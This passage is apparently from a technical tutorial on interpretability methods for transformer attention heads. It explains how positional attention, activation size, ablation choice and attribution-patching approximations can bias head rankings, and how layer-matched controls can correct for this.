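This derivation applies to the first layer of models that add position embeddings to their input. In later layers, token and position information have already mixed. Many newer models rotate the query and key vectors by position instead of adding position embeddings. In both cases, researchers have to estimate positional attention from observed attention patterns.

### How position enters a patching score

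When a researcher patches a head, only the difference between its clean and corrupted outputs can affect the answer. At a given position, let $a_j$ be the head's attention weights in the clean run, $x_j$ its normalised inputs, and *W* the product of its output and value matrices. With primes for the corrupted run, the difference is

$$\Delta h = \sum_j a_j W (x_j - x'_j) + \sum_j (a_j - a'_j)\, W x'_j$$

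If we multiply out the brackets, the two middle terms cancel, leaving the clean output minus the corrupted one. The first sum, the value term, is the effect of different contents at the positions the head attends to. The second, the attention term, is the effect of attending to different positions.

A purely positional head has the same weights in both runs, so its attention term is zero. It only relays whatever changed at the places it always looks. In layer 0, very little has changed. The running example replaces the second "John" with "Mary", and a layer-0 head reads nothing but embeddings, so its inputs differ at that one token. The whole difference in its output is

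$$\Delta h = a_{S} W (x_{S} - x'_{S})$$

where *S* is the position of the second name. A positional head that gives this token no weight from any position has identical outputs in both runs, and its patching score is exactly zero. Softmax weights are never quite zero, so in practice the score would be very small.

A previous-token head in layer 0 is a less extreme case. It attends to the swapped name only from the next token, "gave", so its output changes only there. At the final "to" it attends to "drink" in both runs, so its path-patched direct effect with later attention frozen is zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the prompt's fourteen tokens would also attend to the name from "to", but with a weight of only 1/14.

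The inputs to a positional head in a later layer can differ at any position from the second name onwards, because earlier components have already spread the change. Such a head can score well without attending to the swapped name. Direct logit attribution gives no similar protection in any layer, because it uses a single run.

For comparison, suppose a layer-0 head attends to an earlier copy of the current word. At the second name, it puts 0.7 of its attention on the earlier copy, 0.1 on the other name, 0.1 on its own position and 0.1 on everything else. The earlier copy is the first "John" in the clean run and the first "Mary" in the corrupted run. Ignoring position embeddings, let *D* be the head's output from attending only to "John" minus its output from attending only to "Mary". The value term is 0.1*D*, from the head's own position. The attention term is (0.7 − 0.1)*D* = 0.6*D*, because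 attention moves from one name to the other. The attention term is therefore about six-sevenths of the total change.

The attention term matters even more for the late heads that copy the answer, which Wang and colleagues call Name Mover Heads. These heads attend from the final "to" to the first two names. Activations before the swapped name are the same in both runs at every layer, so the value term for those two names is zero, and any change in what a Name Mover copies from them must come from its attention. Wang and colleagues traced that attention to four S-Inhibition Heads, which alter the Name Movers' queries so that the Name Movers attend less to the first mention of the repeated name. After path-patching all four into those queries, they found that the Name Movers no longer attended selectively to the right name.

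A researcher can measure the two terms with separate patches. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) does this for single heads in models that take in images as well as text. One patch recomputes a head's attention scores using keys from the other run, and another changes the values the head reads but keeps its attention weights. Only the second patch should affect a purely positional head. In the running example, the first patch would have to replace queries as well as keys, since the Name Movers' attention changes through their queries.

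The split is partly arbitrary, because using the corrupted weights in the first sum and the clean inputs in the second gives an equally valid equation that moves the product of the two changes to the other term. If the two versions differ a lot, the size of either term alone isn't meaningful. The two versions are identical for a purely positional head.

### Set-ups in which positional attention raises a score

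The protection depends on the prompts differing at very few tokens, all in corresponding positions. If the replacement name takes two tokens instead of one, every later word shifts by one position, and a patch that matches positions by number inserts the head's output for one word at the position of another. A previous-token head's output then changes at almost every position after the name, even though the words are the same.

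Changing the order of the names has a similar effect. A corrupted prompt could swap the first two names as well as replacing the third: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is still "John", but the prompts now differ at three tokens, so a positional head can pick up a difference in three places. Replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text has a larger effect, because nearly all the inputs change.

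Zero ablation uses a single prompt and removes everything the head writes, including what it writes on every prompt. A positional head in layer 0 could therefore rank first under zero ablation but score zero when patched between matched prompts. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to suspect that the zero-ablation ranking reflects a constant contribution.

### How positional early layers are

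The most direct evidence comes from attempts to replace attention with a fixed pattern. Li, Tai and colleagues (*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, 2026) trained models with 12 layers of 12 heads, the same layout as GPT-2 small. Halfway through training, they measured how much each head's attention varied across texts, picked the 36 heads that varied least, and froze each at its average pattern. They stored each pattern as a bias toward certain absolute positions plus a bias toward certain distances, so the attention weights no longer depended on the words. The heads' outputs still depended on the current text through their value matrices.

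In three training runs, 21 to 24 of the 36 selected heads were among the 48 in the first four layers, compared with 12 if the selection had been spread evenly. Freezing the selected heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.77% by the end of training. Freezing randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer as the selection, raised it by nearly twice as much. The selection therefore reflected something about the individual heads beyond the layer they were in.

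Even so, these heads were not purely positional. Freezing a quarter of the heads at their average attention after training, without letting the model adapt, raised perplexity by 8.2%. The trained model was evidently using some of the differences in attention that the average left out.

The selection also favoured heads with diffuse attention. The selected heads placed 19.0% of their attention on the most recent 64 tokens, against 40.7% for other heads in the same layers. A sharp previous-token head can easily fail the test (see the worked example below), so the figure of 21 to 24 is not a count of all the positional heads in those layers.

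*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) looks for sharper patterns in a model whose attention layers compress their keys and values. It scores 192 heads on 50 short passages by the share of attention they give to the previous token, a five-token window, the first token, and tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. These scores measure only where a head attended, so a head that attended to a particular kind of word could also score highly on the five-token window if such words tended to be nearby.

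Yi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Basin*, make a more general statement about layers. They write the expected attention to a position *p* in layer *l* as a position term *f*(*p*), the same in every layer, plus a content term, and take the ratio of the variances:

$$\rho(l) = \frac{\text{Var}[\text{content term in layer } l]}{\text{Var}[f(p)]}$$

Position dominates below some threshold layer, where the ratio is less than 1, and content dominates above it. But the proof assumes that the variance of the content term grows with depth, which is most of what it sets out to show, and Yi and colleagues do not report measured values of the ratio. In their test, they used attention from different layers to decide where in a prompt to put the most important of five documents, and accuracy was highest with the shallowest layers. This suggests that shallow attention is a good guide to which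 positions a model favours, but it doesn't show that single heads in those layers ignore content.

Another experiment by Yi and colleagues shows how easily attention based on content can be mistaken for attention based on position. Ten models attended more to documents at the beginning and end of a list than to those in the middle, but this pattern vanished when Yi and colleagues removed the punctuation, capital letters and document labels. The models had been responding to the edges of a structure they recognised from its content.

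Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found what looks like the opposite trend. In four models, they estimated how much each of ten word positions contributed to the next-word prediction through each layer's hidden states. The last two positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the total importance in early layers, and their share rose with depth until the final word accounted for nearly all the importance. The distribution of importance across positions was almost the same for scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99.

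The finding is compatible with early heads attending by position because it concerns a different quantity. The unembedding reads only the last position, so all the information that matters for the prediction has to be there by the final layer, regardless of what the heads attended to. Rahimi and colleagues chose their method because attention weights don't reliably indicate what affects the output. For the same reason, their profiles are not evidence about where heads attend.

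Truncating the text is another test that doesn't show whether early heads attend by position. A researcher can cut a long passage down to its last five tokens and measure how much the residual stream changes at each layer. A smaller change in early layers could mean that early heads read mainly nearby tokens, or that later layers amplify a difference that entered early on. Even if early heads do read mainly nearby tokens, their attention within that range could still depend on content.

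The evidence makes positional attention a reasonable first guess for an early head, but only a guess, because about half of the heads in the first four layers of Li and colleagues' models were not selected.

### Checks on a single head

A direct check is to vary the content of only one position. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) does this with an equation, changing one variable at a time over 128 samples and measuring how much each first-layer head's output varies relative to the output's size. The outputs of heads 4 and 8 varied a lot only when the first variable changed. Four other heads attended to the right-hand side of the equation, and the rest had no clear pattern. Variation in the output could come from either term of the split, so it needs comparing with the attention weights, which the paper also examines.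 If the output changes with the contents of one position while the weights don't change, the head is relaying the contents of that position.

The opposite check keeps the words but changes their positions. Changing "John gave" to "John happily gave" puts another token between the second name and the verb. At "gave", a previous-token head now attends to "happily", while a head that attends to the name still attends to "John". Adding a few words at the start of the prompt instead changes the absolute position of every original word but keeps the distances between them. This should not affect a head that always attends one token back, but it should change which word a head attends to if that head always attends to the third token of the text.

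This second check is particularly useful when the task ties content to position. In Huang's lists of repeated words, the earlier copy of a word is always the same distance back if each word is a single token. A head that attends by matching words and a head that always attends that far back would therefore have the same attention pattern. Testing on lists of different lengths would distinguish the two.

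Attention maps can also mislead because they leave out what a head reads. Heads often place a lot of weight on the first token of a text, where there may be little of use. A position with a large weight but a tiny value contributes almost nothing to the head's output. Plotting $a_j \lVert W x_j \rVert$ in place of $a_j$ takes this into account. To explain a patching score, the more relevant plot is

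$$a_j \lVert W(x_j - x'_j) \rVert$$

which is large only where the head looks and the input has changed. The lengths don't add up to the length of the total, since vectors from different positions can cancel. Neither plot includes the attention term, so a small value does not rule out a head that changes where it looks.

The last check asks how much of a head's attention an average over many prompts explains. Li and colleagues show that the average is the best fixed pattern in terms of squared error, and that the variance is the error it leaves. Their equation implies that the mean squared size of the pattern *A* is the squared size of the average $\bar A$ plus the variance, which gives a natural measure of the share explained:

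$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\lVert \bar A \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A \rVert^2}$$

Dividing in this way corrects the preference for diffuse heads. For example, two hypothetical heads might each attend from one position in each 4,000-token text. The first puts all its attention on the previous token in 95% of texts and on another fixed position in the other 5%. The second divides its attention evenly among 100 tokens that it selects by content, which may be anywhere in the text.

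| Head | Variance | Share explained by the average |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token in 95% of texts | 0.095 | 90.5% |
| 100 tokens picked by content | 0.0098 | 2.5% |

Ranking by variance would select the second head as the more fixed of the two, although position explains almost nothing about where it attends. Ranking by the share explained by position puts them in the right order.

The choice of prompts can still distort the result. In prompts built from one template, the names are always in the same positions, so the average will explain nearly all the attention of a head that finds names by their content. Averaging over ordinary text avoids this, but a head that responds to a rare event, such as a repeated name, will then look positional most of the time. It is safer to take the average from varied text and then test whether it predicts the head's attention on the task.

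A related method subtracts the average attention at each distance. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used it in *Physics of Language Models* on models of GPT-2 small's size trained on strings from artificial grammars. Distance was the main influence on attention, but after the subtraction they found a second pattern, in which tokens at the end of one phrase attended to the end of the nearest other phrase. Models with attention based on relative position alone learned the grammars fairly well, but did not match the best models, which could also use content. A head may therefore look strongly positional on a plot even though the most informative part of its attention is what remains after the subtraction.

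*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages by token type instead, for instance over all the times "was" attends to "October". Its method splits a head's deviation from this average into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual values. The method doesn't identify positional heads by itself, because the token-type average misses other things besides positional processing, such as learning from examples in the prompt. A head that deviates a lot from the token-type average but closely follows the positional average is a good candidate for a positional head.

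### A generic relay or a head specific to the behaviour

A positional head may still belong in an explanation of the behaviour. When Li and colleagues selected half of a model's heads, keeping them with fixed attention patterns raised perplexity by 2.5%, while removing them raised it by 3.0%, after the same amount of training text. They also trained models to recall values paired with earlier keys, using eight pairs at a time, and tested them on 64 pairs. The model with a quarter of its heads frozen got 54.4% right, compared with 26% to 29% for ordinary and pruned models, so heads with fixed attention can evidently support a task that depends on content.

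Early heads that attend by position can affect the model's output because later components use the information they relay. Previous-token heads are the standard example. They record at each position which token came before, and an induction head in a later layer uses that record. The previous-token head performs the same operation on any text, and the induction head fails without it. An explanation of copying should include both heads and say that the previous-token head is not specific to copying.

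Gibson describes six heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small that act as relays with a broader use. Their kernels decay slowly, and their combined output is roughly a weighted average of the recent tokens. Neurons in the same layer's MLP use this average to detect general features of a text, such as whether its spelling is British or American. If one of these heads scored well on the running example, it would probably be because the swapped name had entered the average, as any other changed word would.

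As a control, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* patches heads with outputs from a second prompt that follows the same rule but contains different tokens. Any improvement that survives this change must come from something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens, such as the rule or the layout of the prompt. Most of the improvement from a positional relay should disappear, because the relay passes on whichever tokens it finds. If most of the improvement from a layer-0 head survives, the head is probably writing something common to all prompts of that form.

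A researcher can also change an irrelevant word, such as "store", at a position the head attends to, and compare the change in the head's output with the change in the logit difference. If swapping "store" changes the head's output about as much as swapping the name does, the head is passing on information about both words, and any selectivity for names lies in the later components that use its output. Testing the head on unrelated tasks is a further check.

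Head 0.10 shows why several of these checks are necessary. It is one of Gibson's six heads with slowly decaying kernels, which would make it a generic relay. But Wang and colleagues found that it signals a repeated name, which requires attention to content. Both descriptions can be correct if the head spreads its attention widely on most text but gives extra weight to an earlier copy of the current token. The product formula allows this because the content factor depends on both the current token and the one being read. To find out which behaviour produces the head's score on the running example, a researcher could compare its attention at the second name in the two runs. If the weight moves from the first "John" to the first "Mary", the attention term contributes and the head is detecting the repetition. If the weights stay the same, the score comes from relaying the name.

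## Checking whether the size of activations drives the ranking

An early head may also lead a ranking because it writes large vectors. A large vector can shift the logit difference noticeably even if very little of it points toward the answer. To check for this, a researcher has to separate the size of a head's output from everything else that affects its score.

### Three factors in a score

Take the basic patch, which puts a head's clean output into the corrupted run. Let *δ* be the clean output minus the corrupted one, at all positions together. Let *g* be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the head's output, which gives the effect of a very small change in each direction. For a small patch,

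$$\text{effect} \approx g \cdot \delta = \lVert \delta \rVert \times \cos\theta \times \lVert g \rVert$$

where *θ* is the angle between *δ* and *g*. The first factor is the length of the change in the head's output. The second is its alignment with the direction that matters most, which is 1 if the whole change points that way and 0 if none of it does. The third is the downstream gain, the effect of one unit of change in that direction.

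All the heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream at the same point, so they share the same *g*. Two heads in one layer can therefore differ only in length and alignment, while heads in different layers can also differ in gain. Freezing the later heads, the later MLPs and the final scale makes *g* equal to *u*/*s* at the last position, so the gain is the same in every layer. The gain is also the same in every layer for direct logit attribution, which uses the head's whole output in place of *δ*.

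Length can decide the order by itself. Suppose that the gain is 1 for both of these heads:

| Head | Length | Alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Later | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The early head ranks first although its change is almost perpendicular to the direction that matters. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions is typically about ±0.036 (1/√768). A cosine of 0.05 on a single prompt could easily be chance, while 0.2 is more than five times the typical random value.

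Chance alignments change sign from prompt to prompt, so they mostly cancel in an average unless the researcher takes absolute values first. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) does this to keep positive and negative effects from cancelling. With random alignment, a head whose output changes by 10 would then have an average effect of about 0.29, and one whose output changes by 2 would have an average of about 0.06, so the head with the larger change would rank higher even though the direction of its change is meaningless.

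If the early head's alignment stays at 0.05 on every prompt, however, its effect of 0.5 is real. Length then explains why the head ranks first, but it doesn't make the score wrong.

The length has to be measured in the residual stream, after the output matrix. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles the length of the vector between the two matrices. The three factors therefore differ depending on whether they are measured before or after the output matrix, although their product is the same.

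### Early outputs are usually small in absolute terms

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer over most of the model, and is nearly five times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5. According to *LayerRoPE* (2026), the norm often grows by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers. These figures may differ partly because of which positions each measurement includes, since the norm at the first token is often far larger than at the others. In some models, the norm shrinks over part of the depth.

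The stream can grow even if later heads don't write longer vectors, because a sum can grow while its terms stay the same size. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, this is expected before training. Each attention layer and MLP reads a normalised input, so their outputs all have the same expected length, and each is a smaller fraction of the stream than the one before. Training can compensate by making the later weights larger, although weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this.

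In Llama 3.1 70B, the paper found that the outputs grew with depth, but more slowly than the residual stream. Relative to the stream, they stayed roughly constant through the first half, dropped sharply near the middle, with the largest drop in attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Since the stream grew through the first half, attention outputs near the start were smaller than those just before the middle. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs also grow at about the same rate as the stream until around layer 30.

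The usual pattern is therefore the reverse of the example above, where the early head's change was five times as long as the later head's. But these measurements are of whole attention layers, so a particular early head could still write an unusually long vector. They are also measurements of the output rather than *δ*, which is short if the output hardly differs between the two prompts, however long the output is. The measurements for Llama come from only ten maths problems.

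### Why size relative to the stream matters

Later layers read a normalised copy of the stream. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, their computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length. Leaving out the learned weights, a small change *δ* to a stream *r* changes the normalised stream by

$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}\right) \approx \frac{\delta_\perp}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

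where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of *δ* perpendicular to *r*. The part parallel to *r* changes only the length, which normalisation removes. A perpendicular change of length 1 turns a stream of length 5 by about 0.2 radians, or 11 degrees. It turns a stream of length 50 by only 0.02 radians, or about 1 degree.

An early head can therefore have a large effect without writing a long vector, because the next layers read its output while the stream is still short. In the three-factor split, this advantage is part of the gain. It fades as the stream grows, because the head's output stays the same length. Once the stream is 50 units long, a perpendicular output of length 1 turns it by 0.02 radians, whether an early or a late head wrote it. The early head's advantage comes from the layers between the two heads, which the late head's output never reaches.

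The angle is only a rough guide to the gain. After normalising the stream, each layer multiplies it by learned weights, and *LayerRoPE* found that in 16 language models both the size and the direction of these weights vary systematically with depth. Larger weights in a late layer could offset a smaller angle. A few very large coordinates can also account for most of the stream's length without much affecting what the next layer computes. The gradient *g* reflects both effects.

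When frozen, the final normalisation divides every head's output at a given position by the same number *s*, so the heads' order there doesn't change. Because *s* varies between prompts, an average over prompts gives more weight to those where *s* is small. This could reorder heads that are active on different prompts, but it does not favour any layer.

Absolute length therefore matters for direct measures, because they divide all outputs by the same number. For effects that pass through later layers, what matters is length relative to the stream. If outputs grow with depth, their greater length gives late heads an advantage on direct measures, which may be one reason these measures often overestimate the importance of late layers. Total effects can instead favour early heads, whose outputs are small but make up a larger part of the stream that the next layers take as input.

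### What zero, mean and resample ablation remove

The choice of ablation determines how much of a head's output counts towards its score. A head's output is the sum of a constant part (its average over a set of reference prompts) and a part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which removes only the varying part. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another prompt, which changes only the varying part.

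Suppose that a head's constant part has length 10 and its varying part has length 1, in perpendicular directions.

| Ablation | Length of the change | Does it take the model outside its normal range? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 10 | Usually, unless the head sometimes writes almost nothing |
| Mean | 1 | Often, because the average may not resemble any real output |
| Resample | about 1.4 | Less often; the output is real but may not fit the rest of the prompt |

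The figure for resampling is √2 because the varying parts on two unrelated prompts are typically perpendicular. The change may be much smaller between closely matched prompts.

Zero ablation changes this head's output ten times as much as mean ablation does, and almost all of that change doesn't depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They also found that it gave noisy results. More components come after an early head and could depend on its average output, so zero ablation may raise early heads in particular in the ranking, although this would need checking in each model.

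Mean ablation can also replace a head's output with one the head never produces. If a head writes a vector for "Mary" on half the prompts and one for "John" on the other half, its average output represents neither name. Kramár and colleagues exclude both zero and mean ablation from their definition of a component's effect for this reason.

The reference prompts determine which part of an output counts as constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". An average over sentences from the task would have kept the information that one name is repeated, because every task sentence repeats a name. The researchers also averaged separately for each sentence template, so that the word at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

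If an early head ranks at the top under zero ablation but drops under mean ablation, its high rank came from the part of its output that is constant across inputs. The model may well depend on that part, but it can't distinguish one answer from another.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for each head, which is easy for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small but expensive for large models or for individual neurons. Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast approximation. It estimates every score from two forward passes and one backward pass:

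$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a LD \,\big|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This is the same three-factor product, used here to estimate the full effect. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times as fast as exact patching when applied to every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line as the head's output moves from one value to the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out what this leaves out:

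$$\text{effect} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the head's output changes, and *Φ* is the remainder. Doubling the length of *δ* doubles the first term, quadruples the second, and increases the bound on the remainder eightfold. The first-order estimate is therefore most likely to be inaccurate when *δ* is long.

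Attention weights often make gradient-based estimates inaccurate. Suppose a patch raises one attention score from −6 to 2 relative to the other tokens. The attention weight on that token rises from 0.002 to 0.88, but the softmax curve is almost flat at −6, so the gradient there gives an estimated rise of only 0.02. For the reverse patch, the gradient at 2 gives an estimated fall of 0.84, close to the true 0.88. The same pair of prompts can therefore give a bad estimate or a good one, depending on which run supplies the gradient. Kramár and colleagues found many components that attribution patching had missed for this reason, especially queries and keys. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that.

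Kramár and colleagues describe a second kind of error, which occurs when a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel. Head A in the earlier three-head example wrote 1.0 toward the answer, and a later layer erased 0.9 of it. If the gradient overestimates the erasure by 10%, the estimated total effect is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01 instead of 0.1. To avoid this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

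The linear approximation is good for most heads. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He points out that, because of normalisation, whether a change is large depends on its size relative to the stream, so early-layer outputs can be too large for a linear estimate. Zhang and Wang also found a difference between heads and the whole stream in GPT-2 small, with a median error of 5.1% for heads and 42.1% for the residual stream.

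The error also depends on the type of ablation. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, the median error was 4.9% with resampled outputs and 13.2% with zeros. Zero ablation gave the larger error in four of the five settings where Zhang and Wang tried both, as expected if zeroing usually changes the output by a larger amount than resampling does.

The layers where errors are concentrated differ between models. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature changes along the path of each patch, because this rate limits how well a second-order correction can work. In GPT-2, the median estimate fell steadily from 0.065 in layer 0 to 0.0001 in layer 11, but Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, their measure of unreliability was highest in layers 11 to 15. An approximate ranking can therefore have a layer bias that exact patching would not produce, and the direction of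 that bias has to be checked for each model.

### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang's correction adds the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which takes one more backward pass to calculate and doesn't require constructing all of $H$. When the change is very large, they split the patch into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true scores.

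| Model, on the indirect object task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. According to Zhang and Wang, the changes there were so large that the curvature at the starting point was a poor guide to the rest of the path.

A simpler remedy is to patch the highest-scoring heads exactly, which removes false positives but does not find heads that the estimate wrongly ranked low. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, looked for patterns in the errors that would help find such heads. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error was similar across prompts. One can therefore measure the error on a few prompts and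 add its average to later estimates. On factual questions, this method reduced the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any exact measurements on the prompts under study.

### Head 4.11: a large change with a low estimate

A large change can also lower a head's rank, as with head 4.11 of GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang patched this head on the indirect object task and measured the effect on the log-probability of the correct name.

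| Method | Score | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Attribution patching | 0.174 | 27 |
| With second-order correction | 0.404 | 12 |

The first-order estimate is less than a quarter of the true effect, and even the corrected one is only about half. Zhang and Wang use the head as an example of a wider pattern, in which attribution patching underestimates heads with large clean outputs because swapping the names changes those outputs a lot. This lowers only the head's estimated rank, since exact patching measures the whole effect. Nanda notes that the approximation may also err in the other direction, making a backup head look important when exact patching would find little effect.

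Correcting the estimates barely changed the overall ranking's correlation with the exact ranking, which was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. But the share of the true top ten in the estimated top ten rose from 80% to 90%, and the same share for the top twenty rose from 95% to 100%. Researchers who base an explanation on a few heads therefore can't rely much on a good overall correlation to show that those heads are ranked correctly.

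Zhang and Wang call head 4.11 a duplicate-token head, which would mean it attends from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues, who first described the circuit, classify it as a Previous Token Head, and on ordinary text it attends almost exclusively to the preceding token. Zhang and Wang's attention map, which they offer as evidence of duplicate detection, shows the diagonal line that a previous-token head produces. They also describe head 9.9 as working against the answer and head 10.7 as copying it, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found. Zhang and Wang's scores don't depend on these labels, but their explanation of the error in 4.11 does, because they attribute it to an interaction between duplicate detection and the swapped names.

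In the original circuit, the Previous Token Heads write to the position of "went", the word after the first "John", and induction heads use that output in their keys. If head 4.11 acts through those keys, its effect passes through a softmax, where a gradient can easily be misleading. This would explain the low estimate, but Zhang and Wang did not test it.

The head's role also affects which prompts can reveal its contribution. If only the second "John" changes, 4.11 writes the same vector at "went" in both runs, because "went" comes before that "John". Patching the head then can't show its contribution to the induction heads. Its exact score was high, so probably either Zhang and Wang's swap also changed the earlier names or the head affected the answer by another route.

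### What to report beside a ranking

Three measurements help readers judge whether activation size drives a ranking. Each is most useful when reported as a median and range for all the heads in a layer, with the top-ranked heads marked, so that readers can see whether those heads are unusual for their layer.

| Measurement | Formula | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Output norm | ‖*a*‖, and ‖*δ*‖ for the change | Heads that lead because they write or change a lot; a large ‖*a*‖ with a small ‖*δ*‖ indicates a mostly constant output |
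| Norm relative to the stream | ‖*δ*⊥‖ / ‖*r*‖, with *r* taken just before the head writes | Early heads whose outputs are short but turn the stream a lot |
| Alignment | cos *θ* between *δ* and *g* | Long changes that are almost perpendicular to the direction that matters |

For direct logit attribution, *a* replaces *δ* and *u* replaces *g*. The measurements should cover the positions where the head acts. The first token is best treated separately, because its residual stream vector is unusually long and can distort an average. In models like GPT-2, whose normalisation subtracts the mean of each vector, the researcher should subtract that mean before measuring lengths.

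The first-order product should appear next to the exact score, because its three factors can explain the score only if the product and the score roughly agree. For head 4.11, the product is 0.174 and the exact score is 0.765, so most of the score comes from curvature.

Where they do agree, dividing each score by ‖*δ*‖ and sorting again shows how much length contributed to the order. In the example with lengths of 10 and 2, the scores become 0.05 and 0.2, and the later head moves to the top. The new order isn't necessarily fairer, since the model receives the longer vector. If early heads still lead after the division, the reason must be their alignment or gain. Heads in the same layer have the same gain, so comparing the early heads with others in their layer can separate the two.

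## Comparing heads fairly across layers: matched controls and normalisation

Heads in the same layer share any advantage that comes from their depth, so if an early head ranks high only because it is early, the other heads in its layer should score almost as high. Huang compared heads within layers for the word-copying task in GPT-2 small, where four of the five top-ranked heads are in layers 0 and 1.

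### Five leading heads and their neighbours

Huang generated 200 of the word-list prompts described earlier, whose correct continuation is the fourth word, and split them in half before measuring any head. Huang chose heads using the discovery half and measured them on the held-out half. A head's score is the total effect of zero-ablating it, measured as the drop in the correct word's log-probability. Zeroing is a harsh intervention, and Huang did not repeat the study with average or resampled outputs.

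The five highest-scoring heads on the discovery half were heads 0.0, 0.7, 1.3, 11.0 and 0.10 (layer.head). Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as those five.

| Heads | Mean effect on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five leading heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (5th to 95th percentile) |
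| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (5th to 95th percentile) |

A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. The other heads in the same layers had an eighth of this effect on average, so being in those layers explains at most a small part of it. The random draws could include the five leading heads, which raises the random average. Without those five, the rest of the model would average about 0.015, so the other heads in these layers are somewhat stronger than typical heads but far weaker than the leading five.

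None of the 1,000 draws from the same layers matched the leading heads, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The neighbouring heads' average is more informative about layer bias than this p-value. The five leading heads had the highest scores in the model on the discovery half, so all their neighbours scored lower there. The ranking barely changed between the halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the neighbours were almost certain to score lower on the held-out half too. The p-value could have been just as small if the neighbours had averaged 0.35, in which case the layer would have accounted for most of the effect.

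Comparing a head with others in its layer can show that not every head there would rank as high, but it doesn't show how much the head's depth magnifies its effect. Suppose later layers double the effect of everything written in layer 0. A head that would have scored 0.2 now scores 0.4, and the other heads in its layer rise from 0.02 to 0.04. The head still stands out from them, but the doubling has moved it above a head in layer 8 that scores 0.3.

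Huang repeated the study on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers. Three of its five leading heads were in layer 0 (heads 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9), and the others were heads 3.2 and 5.0. The five heads had an average effect of 0.586 nats, compared with 0.054 for other heads from the same layers.

### Are the five heads specific to copying?

A head can stand out from its neighbours and still affect almost everything the model does. To test for this, Huang measured the same heads on addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20 and subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. Removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.273 nats on average, two-thirds of its effect on copying. The difference between the two effects averaged 0.139 nats.

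For random heads, the difference between the tasks averaged 0.011 and ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, which includes the leading heads' 0.139. The p-value was 0.078. Huang then reran the study with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result. The five heads still had much larger effects than both sets of controls, but the difference between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying in GPT-2 small. In DistilGPT2, the difference was much larger, at 0.492 nats, with a p-value of 0.001.

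Arithmetic is a weak comparison for this model because it got none of the 200 sums right and gave the correct answers a typical probability of about 0.0006. A change in such a small probability can reveal a general disturbance, but it can't show that a head helps with arithmetic. A second task that the model performs well would be more informative. The random heads in this test also came from the whole model. If heads in layer 0 tend to affect every task, it would be more relevant to test whether the five leading heads' effects are more specific to copying than those of other heads in the same layer.

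If Huang had measured accuracy, any head that damaged copying would have looked specific to copying, because arithmetic accuracy was already zero and could not fall further.

### Building a layer-matched control

A layer-matched control can follow Huang's procedure with a few additions:

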